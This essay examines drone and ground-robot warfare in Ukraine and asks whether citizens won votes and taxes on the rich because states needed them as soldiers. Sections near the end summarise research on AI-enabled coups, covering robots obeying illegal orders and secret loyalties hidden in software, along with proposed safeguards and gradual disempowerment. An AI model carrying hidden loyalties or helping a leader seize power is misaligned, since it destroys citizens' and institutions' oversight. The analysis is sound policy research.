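Losing several robots to save one soldier can make financial sense for a government that compensates the families of the dead. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias (about $340,000) for each soldier killed, enough to buy about 35 robots. In November 2025 a medical battalion lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier who had been wounded 33 days earlier. The seventh hit a mine and came under drone attack, but its armoured capsule protected him and it brought him out.

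### Cables and software against jamming

An FPV drone sends its video to the pilot over a radio link, which jammers drown out with noise. The link is usually weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal, and a small error at that stage makes the drone miss. Russian troops mount jammers on ground robots ahead of their own positions, facing backwards, to disrupt Ukrainian drones that have flown past the robots.

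One solution is a fiber-optic cable that unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries video and commands. The spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or break. According to Mappes and colleagues, Russia had already fielded such drones in Kursk and Ukraine by the time Ukraine finished testing its own in December 2024. Russia's fiber-optic drones have since pushed the kill zone further behind Ukrainian lines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). This gave Ukraine another reason to deliver supplies by robot.

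The cable doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs, because each drone still requires one from launch to impact. Both armies adopted it anyway, and Russia was first although it has more soldiers. This suggests that jamming can drive a major change in drones even without a shortage of soldiers. It also weakens the fourth premise, because the armies found a way to keep a person in control despite jamming.

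The other solution is software that guides the drone on its final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows its image and steers itself in, even if the link fails. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon, but the software can reduce the number of people needed. If a drone flown by hand hits one target in five and a guided one hits three in five, the same team can hit three times as many targets with the same number of launches.

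### Who chooses the target

In most of these attacks a person still chooses what to hit. At Lyptsi every drone had a pilot. The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid has added software to its ground robots that helps operators spot enemy soldiers.

Reports of fully autonomous attacks are harder to assess. Severini writes that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed people. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, names two systems, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's V2U. The Saker Scout can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio link. It is an autonomous weapon if it then searches for a new target, but not if it only finishes an attack that a pilot began. The V2U carries an Nvidia chip and identifies targets without an operator, so it is also an autonomous weapon if it then attacks them.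 Outsiders can identify the chip in a wrecked drone but may not be able to tell whether a person chose its target, so they often depend on what armies and manufacturers disclose.

Automation of movement is advancing more openly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* describes a combat mission of nearly 20 kilometres in which software drove the robot. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports that the manufacturer Tencore announced a 17-hour route and called it the first operation of its kind. Long autonomous drives like these reduce operators' work, as bomber navigation software does, but do not let the robot choose targets.

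### Does Russia have less need of robots?

Russia uses large numbers of drones, although Severini suggested that it might do without advanced robots because it can mobilize many men and has limited access to advanced electronics. A Ukrainian commander put Russia's drone personnel at 100,000, a figure that may be too high. That would be about one for every seven Russian troops in Ukraine. Ukraine's 80,000 drone personnel amount to about one in eleven of the 880,000 troops it had in January 2025. Russia also keeps attacking with small groups of infantry, suffering heavy casualties.

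Severini's prediction fits the ground war better. By 1 April 2026, photographs and videos had confirmed the loss of 71 Russian ground robots and 207 Ukrainian ones, which suggests that Ukraine used far more. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone development centre, admitted that Russian use had declined. *Robots in arms* reports that robots are still so scarce that a Russian commander finds it easier to risk a soldier than a valuable machine. Some Russian units use horses to carry supplies.

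Russia fell behind Ukraine in ground robots before it lost access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so that loss can't fully explain the lag. Ukraine formed its first ground robot companies in the first half of 2024, and Russia began to catch up much later. Many Russian robots relied on Starlink until February 2026, when the blocking of unregistered terminals in Ukraine cut them off. Most units had to return to radio, which hills and jammers interrupt, and some operators now have to stay near their robots. A shortage of electronics explains little of the lag, because Russian manufacturers can buy parts from China and sanctions barely affect them.

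The lag may also be shrinking. Ukraine said in November that it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026). The General Staff counted 3,213 since 2022. Some robots may survive a hit, which could explain part of the difference, but either number implies many more Russian robots than the photographs show.

Russian soldiers have become expensive to recruit and to lose. Recruiting one costs 2.8 million rubles, which would buy almost three Kuryers, Russia's most common ground robot. If he dies, the state owes his family the price of another 15 to 17. At these prices Russia should be sending robots wherever they work. But the commander who orders an attack pays neither the bonus nor the compensation, and he may have to wait for a replacement if he loses a robot. So the army can act as if soldiers were cheap while the treasury pays heavily for them, much as conscription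 hides the cost of a soldier from a defence ministry.

Cost explains the use of small aerial drones better than a shortage of soldiers does. Ukraine turned to FPV drones on a large scale when it ran short of artillery shells in the winter of 2023 to 2024, and Russia, which had more shells and more men, soon bought them in vast numbers too. Manpower seems to matter most for ground robots, which Ukraine adopted earlier than Russia and uses more. Ukraine's better satellite links and its points system probably contributed to this difference, so it is unclear how much is due to the shortage of soldiers.

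### Clearing and holding ground

Ukraine has used robots to capture positions, but rarely to hold them. In the summer of 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent two explosive robots and several aerial drones against a Russian shelter while its infantry waited five kilometres away. After the first robot blew up the entrance, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to surrender. The infantry then occupied the shelter without firing a shot. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time, captured a position and taken prisoners without using infantry.

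In the best-known case of a robot holding ground, one armed with a heavy machine gun reportedly kept Russian troops from passing a village intersection for about six weeks. The Insider reports that operators drove it out each morning and brought it back each evening, while the Atlantic Council describes maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The robot's control of the area was limited because it could block the road with its gun but could not search the houses beside it.

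Larger attacks can fail outright. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 anti-tank launchers, and eight carried explosives. Russian drones defeated the robots, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

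When small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers still have to clear the buildings and stay there. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that robots reduce casualties but cannot yet replace people at scale. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, is more optimistic and argued that units actively using ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. Counting robot missions cannot settle that disagreement, because a robot that delivers ammunition replaces a driver or a soldier carrying a backpack. A brigade could move all its supplies by robot and still lack the infantry to fill its trenches.

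## Did citizens win rights because states needed soldiers?

Ukraine's shortage of infantry gives reluctant men some influence over their government, which was slow to lower the draft age and still exempts men under 25. The fifth premise is that citizens lose this influence when machines do the fighting. It relies on the theory that ordinary people won votes, welfare and higher taxes on the rich because rulers needed them as soldiers.

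### The bargain

The theory starts with a way of fighting that favours large armies. A ruler who wants to win then needs many soldiers who will turn up and fight hard. Because they can hide, desert or fight badly, he offers them something in return, such as the vote, a pension or a tax on the people who stayed at home and got rich. The fifth premise adds that when armies need fewer people, governments take these rewards back or stop adding to them. This premise could be false even if the rest of the theory is true, because the rewards may last after the need for soldiers has ended.

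The sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the theory's usual measure, the military participation ratio, in 1954. He argued that inequality tends to fall as the ratio rises, because rulers who arm many people have to treat them better. He considered obedience separately, so in his scheme a despot could have a mass army and fairly equal subjects.

*Forged Through Fire*, by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth, follows the bargain from ancient Greece to the present. In their account, as outlined in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Rome raised a large infantry by admitting more people to citizenship. Medieval heavy cavalry needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept their power. Gunpowder made large infantries necessary again, so elites had to concede some rights. In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, they write that governments desperate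 for soldiers "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man".

Ferejohn thinks professional armies, automation and robots make ordinary people less important to defence, and worries that democracy may wither unless the state needs them for something else.

The timing of democracy doesn't fit this account well. A reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay that expects smart weapons to weaken democracy, objected that archers, pikemen and guns had clearly overtaken mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth partly explain this by arguing that kings could hire soldiers, so for centuries they needed money more than willing men and shared power with the people who had money.

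### Conscription and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and voting rights in countries where some men still lacked the vote. Their data had 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year. In these data, governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

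A country with conscription had an 11.9 percent chance of widening the vote in each year of war and a 2.3 percent chance in each year of peace. Without conscription, the chance was about 1.5 percent a year, in war or peace. If those chances stayed constant, a conscript state that fought for five years would have a 47 percent chance of widening the vote at least once, compared with 7 percent for a state without conscription.

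Ingesson and colleagues also asked whether rulers might have extended rights to reward soldiers or because they feared them. Fear should be greatest just after a war, when armed men come home, and it should lead to broader reforms such as free elections. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even after wars, so they favoured the reward explanation. Conscription also had no effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women, as one would expect when states drafted only men.

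Both findings offer limited support for the fifth premise. Peacetime conscription made no statistically significant difference, so ending a peacetime draft may take little influence away from citizens. The sample also drops each country once all its men can vote, so it cannot show whether governments later take votes back. But in a separate test of established democracies, those without conscription were no more likely to become dictatorships or suffer coups.

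Other research puts more weight on fear of revolution. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data to conclude that poorer classes won the vote by threatening revolution, while politicians gave it to women to gain electoral support. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, measured the threat in European countries between 1820 and 1938 by counting revolutionary events in neighboring countries. They found strong evidence that the threat prompted voting reform and some evidence that war did too.

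It is hard to attribute the expansion of voting rights in any one country to a single cause. Ingesson and colleagues cite Germany, where all men could vote after unification in 1871, following a war fought by conscripts. But the North German Confederation had already introduced this in 1867, before that war, and some historians think Bismarck wanted rural voters who would support the crown, according to *Global Struggle for Suffrage Expansion*. Prussia had also fought Austria with conscripts in 1866, so the vote may still have been a reward for military service.

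Canada gave the vote to everyone in its armed forces in 1917, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and those under 21. This rewarded soldiers, but the government was also choosing its electorate. It took the vote from many immigrants born in enemy countries and won that year's election on a promise of conscription.

Britain adopted conscription in 1916 and dropped the property qualification for male voters in 1918. The 1918 law also let women vote if they were over 30 and met a property test, which excluded many of the young women who had made munitions. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts countries by how women gained the vote. In 44 percent, women gained it gradually, after some men already had it, and their success depended on politicians who expected women to support their party. In another 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage.

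*Democracy and International Conflict* offers an economic model that links war to voting rights without relying on a need for soldiers. The model assumes that poorer citizens pay a smaller share of the taxes that fund weapons and so will approve more of them. Elites who want a strong army therefore let poorer people vote. The evidence is case studies of Britain, France and the United States. If the model is right, a government that wants an expensive army of robots would still have a reason to let poorer people vote.

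### Wars and taxes on the rich

Before 1914 no country taxed its highest earners at more than 10 percent, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in an interview in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Top income tax rates rose quickly with the First World War, from 7 to 77 percent in the United States and from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919 in France, according to figures from Scheve and David Stasavage that Michigan Radio reports.

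Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, use data from 20 countries over two centuries to explain why top tax rates rose. Governments conscripted workers but not wealth, and owners of capital profited from wartime orders, so taxing the rich was a way to even out the sacrifice. Mobilization for war explained the rise much better than the spread of the vote or high inequality did. Among states that mobilized, democracies raised their top rates much more than the others.

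The argument did not depend on conscription. In a 1914 speech quoted in *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015), two years before Britain began conscription, the British minister David Lloyd George said that men who could not volunteer would not begrudge "a fair share of their possessions". A large professional army that suffered heavy losses might therefore have a similar effect to a conscript army.

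The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served led to large increases in top tax rates, and concluded that democracy did not drive progressive taxation. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reprints her summary. The reason for the link between mass war and taxes is disputed. A review in the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* accepts the link but finds only weak evidence that fairness explains it. Governments might simply have needed the money. Scheve replies that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

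Taxes on the rich are also the clearest case of a wartime concession that faded. Top rates fell sharply in the later twentieth century, even as total tax revenue kept growing, from an average of 9 percent of national income in 1900 to 20 percent in 1950 and eventually 43 percent. Governments collected and spent more but took a smaller share of it from the rich. Scheve does not expect the old rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers are likely to fight future wars, leaving most people with no sacrifice for the rich to compensate.

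### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

If mass armies produced these concessions, it matters when the armies appeared and why they shrank. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They recorded the size of each power's forces in every year of war for which they could find figures, 443 in all.

| Century | Average wartime force | Average share of population |
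|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the jump in army size to railways. An army of several million men on foot would have starved because it had to find food along the way. Trains could supply an army that large, and the telegraph let generals command it. They set the turning point at 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. After that, wartime forces were on average about two million larger than before, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

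Britain is a test case for whether railways made larger armies possible, because they could help its army much more than its navy. Between 1813 and 1917, the number of British sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent.

The French Revolution had no comparable effect on army size across the thirteen powers. The French army reached 732,000 men in 1794, twice its peak in the 1740s, but that was only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share soon fell back. By 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812. Eloranta and Hoffman, however, write in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that the wars of the Revolutionary period changed the nature of warfare. Onorato and colleagues measure only army size, and the Revolution may have changed how men fought or what they thought they were owed.

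The share of people in uniform during wars fell by about two percentage points after 1970, the date the three researchers chose for when cruise missiles became effective. This brought it almost back to its level before the railways. They argue that a state that can hit distant targets precisely has less use for a huge army, which would itself be an easy target.

Armies certainly shrank, but it is less certain that missiles were the reason. The evidence that missiles affected army size is weaker than the evidence that railways did. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller forces disappears when both world wars are left out. Measures of nuclear weapons give similar results, so the data cannot separate their effect from that of missiles. Countries that acquired cruise missiles were also not significantly more likely to give up conscription.

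Most of the decline in the share of Americans in uniform happened before modern AI. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, or 8.6 percent of its population. The share was about 1.1 percent when the draft ended in 1973 and is about 0.4 percent now. Replacing half of today's force with robots would lower it by another 0.2 percentage points. If citizens lost influence because the army no longer needed them, they lost nearly all of it before robots could replace soldiers. South Korea is different because it still drafts most of its young men.

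The dates also rule out mass armies as the cause of some early reforms. France gave all men the vote in 1848, after a revolution and before the turning point of 1859. By 1856 every American state had dropped its property test for white men, when the regular army had well under 20,000 soldiers. Some reformers there argued that men who served in the militia deserved a vote, so military service mattered even without a mass army.

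### Conscript dictatorships and democracies without armies

Prussia made conscription universal in 1813, although richer men still found ways to avoid it. From 1849 it divided voters for its lower house into three classes according to the taxes they paid, so that a small rich minority had as much weight as the poor majority. That voting system lasted until 1918, through three major wars fought by conscripts.

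Reason's *Marxists* (1985) reports that the Soviet Union had 16.3 soldiers for every thousand people in the 1980s, compared with 9.1 in the United States. The ratio rose by an average of 282 percent after Marxist takeovers in the ten countries where the magazine could compare the years before and after. North Korea keeps more than a million of its roughly 26 million people in uniform, one of the highest ratios in the world, and its people cannot choose their government.

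South Korea had universal conscription and some 600,000 troops throughout its decades of military rule. More than 30 years of conscription had not produced free presidential elections, but it did not stop mass protests from bringing them about in 1987.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's explanation for the dictatorships is that they raised armies by "instilling fear, promising economic benefits, and appealing to national pride". The rewards need not be political. In an early draft of their study, Onorato and colleagues point out that Chinese communist soldiers in the 1940s fought after land reform had abolished the privileges of landlords.

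These replies defend the theory by broadening it until it no longer predicts that soldiers will gain rights. If fear, land, pride and votes all count as ways to win cooperation, every large army fits. One can still defend the narrower claim that states which already have a parliament and some voters tend to extend the vote to more people when they send conscripts to war. This claim matches the results of Ingesson and colleagues, but we can infer little from it about dictatorships.

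Democracies have also done without mass armies. New Zealand let all men vote in 1879 and all women in 1893, when it had only a tiny permanent force. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, gave women the vote the next year, and has held competitive elections ever since. In Switzerland, where almost all men served in the militia, women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

### What happened after the draft ended

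Many states gave up conscription after 1970, including the United States in 1973, Argentina in the 1990s, France and Spain in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011. If citizens owed their rights to the draft, they should have lost some of those rights afterward. Researchers do not seem to have compared rights, welfare and equality before and after the change across all these countries, so the evidence comes from individual countries and from studies of related questions.

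None of these countries took the vote away from a class of citizens when it ended the draft. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam, and kept it there after the draft ended. Argentina had military coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, while it had conscription, and none has succeeded since conscription ended. But Argentina had already returned to democracy in 1983, so ending the draft did not cause the drop in coups. Ending conscription was itself a gain in freedom for the young men who would have been drafted.

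Welfare did not shrink overall either. Public social spending in France rose from about 28 percent of national income in 2000 to about 31 percent two decades later. Much of the increase went to pensions and health care for a growing number of people too old to serve as soldiers, so the young could have lost support even as total spending rose.

The link between conscription and economic equality is the most doubtful. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1973, when the draft ended, to 28 percent in 1988. By common estimates, the richest 1 percent's share of national income rose from about a tenth in the 1970s to nearly a fifth in the 2010s. But Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and kept a top rate of 75 percent or more until 1979. Germany and Sweden cut their top rates while they still had conscription, Germany from 56 to 42 percent between 1989 and 2005 and Sweden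 from over 80 to about 50 percent by 1991.

The tax cuts came at similar times in countries with and without a draft, which counts against the end of conscription as their cause. The timing does fit Scheve and Stasavage's view that the case for high tax rates cannot be sustained without a mass war, since none of these countries had fought one since 1945.

A smaller army can also leave poor people with fewer ways out of poverty. *Bringing the Military Back In* compares countries between 1990 and 2003 by how much they spent per soldier, a rough measure of how far they relied on equipment. Higher spending per soldier went with slower economic growth, especially in the poorest countries, partly because the labour force grew more slowly. Armies that rely on people may give recruits jobs and training that help them move up. Governments could replace those jobs and training, and losing them does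 not by itself make citizens less powerful.

Poorer citizens may even want machines to replace soldiers. *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) describes the political scientist Jonathan Caverley's argument that they gain from an army of machines because fewer of them die and taxpayers bear more of the cost. On his account, voters use their influence so that the state no longer needs them as soldiers.

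### Lasting institutions or a mistaken theory

A defender of the fifth premise can reply that institutions outlast the conditions that created them. Once everyone can vote, no party wins an election by proposing to disenfranchise half the voters. Courts, trade unions and pension funds gain members and staff who defend them. The loss of influence would then show only after decades or in a crisis, so 50 quiet years without a draft would prove little.

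American history shows that such protection can fail. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and in 1870 a constitutional amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. From 1890 southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to stop most Black men from voting, and most Black southerners could not vote again until the 1960s. By 1890 the federal government no longer needed Black men as soldiers, but it had also withdrawn the troops who protected Black voters, and white southerners had used violence to regain control. The case suggests that a right won through service is in danger when its holders are a minority whom the majority wants to exclude.

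The reply that institutions delay the theory's effects can explain away any evidence unless someone states how fast institutions should decay. If the theory is right and institutions only delay its effects, democracies should become more likely to break down with each decade after they give up mass armies, whereas if the theory is wrong, the risk should not depend on how long ago they did so. Ingesson and colleagues did not test this, because they recorded whether a country had conscription in the previous year, not how long it had gone without it.

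Recent cases show no clear link between conscription and democracy. Hungary ended conscription in 2004, and its democracy weakened after 2010. Democracy also weakened over the same period in Turkey, which still drafts men, and in India, which has not had a draft since independence.

Dozens of countries became democratic between 1974 and 2000, after the great powers' armies had begun to shrink, and few of them were fighting a mass war. Because these democracies were new, old institutions cannot explain their citizens' rights. This is evidence against the claim that people win rights mainly as soldiers. However, some of these countries copied institutions that others had created during mass wars, so a defender of the claim could still argue that the rights came from an earlier bargain between states and soldiers elsewhere.

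Young people used to matter to governments both as voters and as possible soldiers, and in aging societies there are fewer of them. If military service gave them influence, spending on education, housing and child benefits should fall relative to pensions after a draft ends, by more than young people's shrinking share of the electorate would predict. In countries that have brought the draft back, such as Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia, conscripts should gain something beyond the pay the army has to offer that young people in similar countries without a draft do not get. If neither difference appears after a few decades, the simplest explanation will be that the state's need for soldiers never secured their rights.

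## What citizens can withhold: obedience, work and taxes

Besides military service, a government needs police and soldiers who will carry out orders against other citizens, workers who keep the economy running, and taxpayers. Citizens have leverage when they can refuse something that the government cannot easily get elsewhere. They usually have to refuse together, because a worker who strikes alone loses his job. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that ordinary citizens have had unusual influence since industrialisation partly because industry gathered workers in cities and large workplaces, where they could organise.

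### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who obey

A ruler who wants to stay in power against the will of most of the population needs people who will use force for him, or at least look ready to, and those people sometimes refuse.

| Place and year | Order | What the forces did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | Fire on protesting crowds | Fired one day and mutinied the next | The tsar abdicated within days |
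| Gwangju, 1980 | Crush an uprising against military rule | Killed more than 160 civilians by the official count | General Chun Doo-hwan became president |
| Manila, 1986 | Attack rebel soldiers whom crowds were protecting | Marines stopped, and some pilots changed sides | President Marcos fled |
| Beijing, 1989 | Clear Tiananmen Square | One general refused, but other units killed hundreds or more | The Communist Party kept power |
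| Moscow, 1991 | Storm the Russian parliament | Commandos would not attack | The coup collapsed |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Clear protesters from the capital | Obeyed, while Saudi-led troops guarded key sites | The monarchy kept power |

These cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they do not show how often soldiers refuse. They also do not prove that refusal alone brought governments down, because soldiers try to guess which side will win and tend to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

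A single refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown, and rulers could get around reluctant soldiers long before anyone built a military robot. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and other officers led the army into the city. Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad, so they had few ties to the protesters there.

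### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end it, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. If soldiers had removed 40 of those 190 before the vote, it would have failed.

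Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, later revealed that President Yoon had ordered exactly that, telling him by phone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak stopped his troops after commanders at the scene reported "We cannot proceed", according to The Korea Times (2024). He had received the same order from the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and said three days after the declaration that he had judged it clearly illegal and defied it (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024).

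The courts have judged the officers more harshly than early accounts did. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other former commanders to between 10 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The court found that they had sent troops to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised teams to arrest politicians.

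I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* presents Colonel Cho Sung-hyun as a hidden hero who told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly. Prosecutors have since indicted him and say he did not refuse orders (Asia Business Daily, *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). They have evidence that he passed on the instruction to drag out lawmakers and told units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in their vehicles and take batons (Herald Business, *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*). Both accounts may be partly right, since an officer can pass on an order and then stall.

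Other forces obeyed their orders. According to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, the national police chief carried out Yoon's orders although he knew they were unlawful, and about 300 officers stood at the Assembly's entrances. According to The Korea Times (2024), a lawmaker said in a press release six days after the declaration that some counterintelligence personnel, whose command was to send people to the Election Commission, had resisted in various ways. Soldiers still entered the commission, took the staff's phones and filmed its computers.

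Civilians also slowed the soldiers down. Park You-soo, a security officer at the Assembly, held on to two soldiers as they pushed past its staff, according to Park's *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026). When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police" (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025)). The court's description seems the fairest, since few soldiers openly refused but enough moved slowly for the lawmakers to vote.

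South Korea drafted its young men in both 1980 and 2024, and in both years its leaders sent special forces, so conscription does not explain why soldiers obeyed the first time and hesitated the second. The soldiers who entered the Assembly in 2024 were mostly career professionals. But they had grown up in a democracy that had put Chun on trial for his coup and the killings in Gwangju, so they knew that obeying could send them to prison. The defence ministry now plans to change the law, which requires soldiers to obey orders, so that they can object to an order they think unlawful and in certain cases refuse it, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in June 2026.

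The part of Yoon's plan that relied on drones met less resistance. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). A small crew can launch a drone without knowing why, whereas the hundreds of soldiers at the Assembly could see what they were doing. Even remotely operated machines can therefore reduce the number of people in a position to refuse.

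### Machines loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on their citizens' cooperation. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, and have to earn and keep their loyalty. A leader could instead build AI systems that obey only him, and robots that replace soldiers would let him seize power without human support.

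The number of people a coup depends on affects its chance of success. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 51 percent. Real commanders watch one another, however, so all ten may obey if the leader seems certain to win, and none may obey if the leader seems to be losing.

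Davidson and colleagues do not expect militaries to build such a system on purpose. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because a rival is arming. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders without making clear which comes first, and the robots carry out an illegal order. Other routes to a coup include hacking the robots or hiding a secret loyalty in their software. Plotters might not need to control the whole army. In 1967, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) while other units failed to intervene.

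A coup without soldiers' cooperation would depend on robots that can fully replace them. Ukraine's ground robots still need infantry to search houses and occupy what they capture. Coup plotters would have to seize ministries and broadcasters and hold them among crowds, which is close to the work that today's robots do worst. Remotely controlled robots would also still depend on people's obedience. The machine-only attack near Lyptsi involved almost 100 people, any of whom could have refused to take part.

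Machines could even follow the law more strictly than soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse illegal orders, including those from the head of state. They admit this is hard to design. Armies may not trust software to overrule a general, a leader could feed it false information, and software that follows the letter of the law may accept a loophole that a human officer would reject.

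They therefore propose combining several safeguards. No individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so major orders would need approval from several senior officials and perhaps a judge. Governments should buy military AI from more than one developer, and outside auditors with full access to its training data should search it for hidden loyalties. AI systems should refuse to help anyone weaken these protections. A leader who tried to remove the safeguards would need companies or legislators to cooperate on some of them, and the attempt would alert his opponents.

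Events in Seoul suggest that approval by several officials is a weak safeguard if the leader appoints them all. Yoon's defence minister and at least five senior commanders went along with him, and the hesitation came mostly from people below them. An army that replaces those people with autonomous systems would need to give a veto to someone the president can't dismiss, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, which would have to answer within minutes.

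### Work and taxes

If robots replaced only soldiers, citizens would keep most of their other sources of leverage. South Korea had 450,000 troops in 2025 and about 29 million people in work, so replacing every soldier would remove fewer than 2 percent of the people whose labour the country needs. Citizens would lose more leverage if machines also did most civilian work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence a state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and partly because it cannot function without them. A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to provide schools and the rule of law even if nobody demands them. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

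If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, and the government would lose less by ignoring citizens. AI could also do the jobs of police and officials and draft laws too complicated for people to follow. No one would have to plan this, because a state that kept people in these jobs would fall behind rivals that automated them, and governments would automate them through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

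Taxes on wages could not fund a modern state in such an economy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood:

largest possible labour tax revenue ÷ national income = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to workers, and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce taxed work when taxes rise. In the United States, *s* has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If *ε* is 0.5, the government could collect at most 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of national income, by taxing work. If AI reduced workers' share to 10 percent, the maximum would be 9.5 percent, which is less than many aging countries spend on pensions alone.

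Irwin and colleagues would replace the lost revenue with a tax on the use of AI models, charged where customers use them. That would keep the state solvent but would not restore citizens' leverage, because the government would depend on sales of AI. Paying everyone an income from the proceeds has a similar drawback. People on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor govern have much less influence than people who earn wages and pay taxes, according to The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues add that the government would gain leverage over its citizens, since it could threaten to stop the payments.

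The American wage share also counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It held steady through electrification, assembly lines and computers because people moved into jobs that machines could not do. The researchers reply that AI could take over the new jobs too, so the disagreement depends on whether AI eventually does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

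### What oil states show

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because they already get much of their revenue without taxing citizens' work. According to the theory, a ruler who doesn't need taxes doesn't have to offer representation in return, and can spend the oil money on police or on buying loyalty.

Early comparisons supported the theory. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. In 2011 the economist Kevin Tsui used the dates and sizes of oil discoveries to estimate that finding 100 billion barrels puts a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after three decades.

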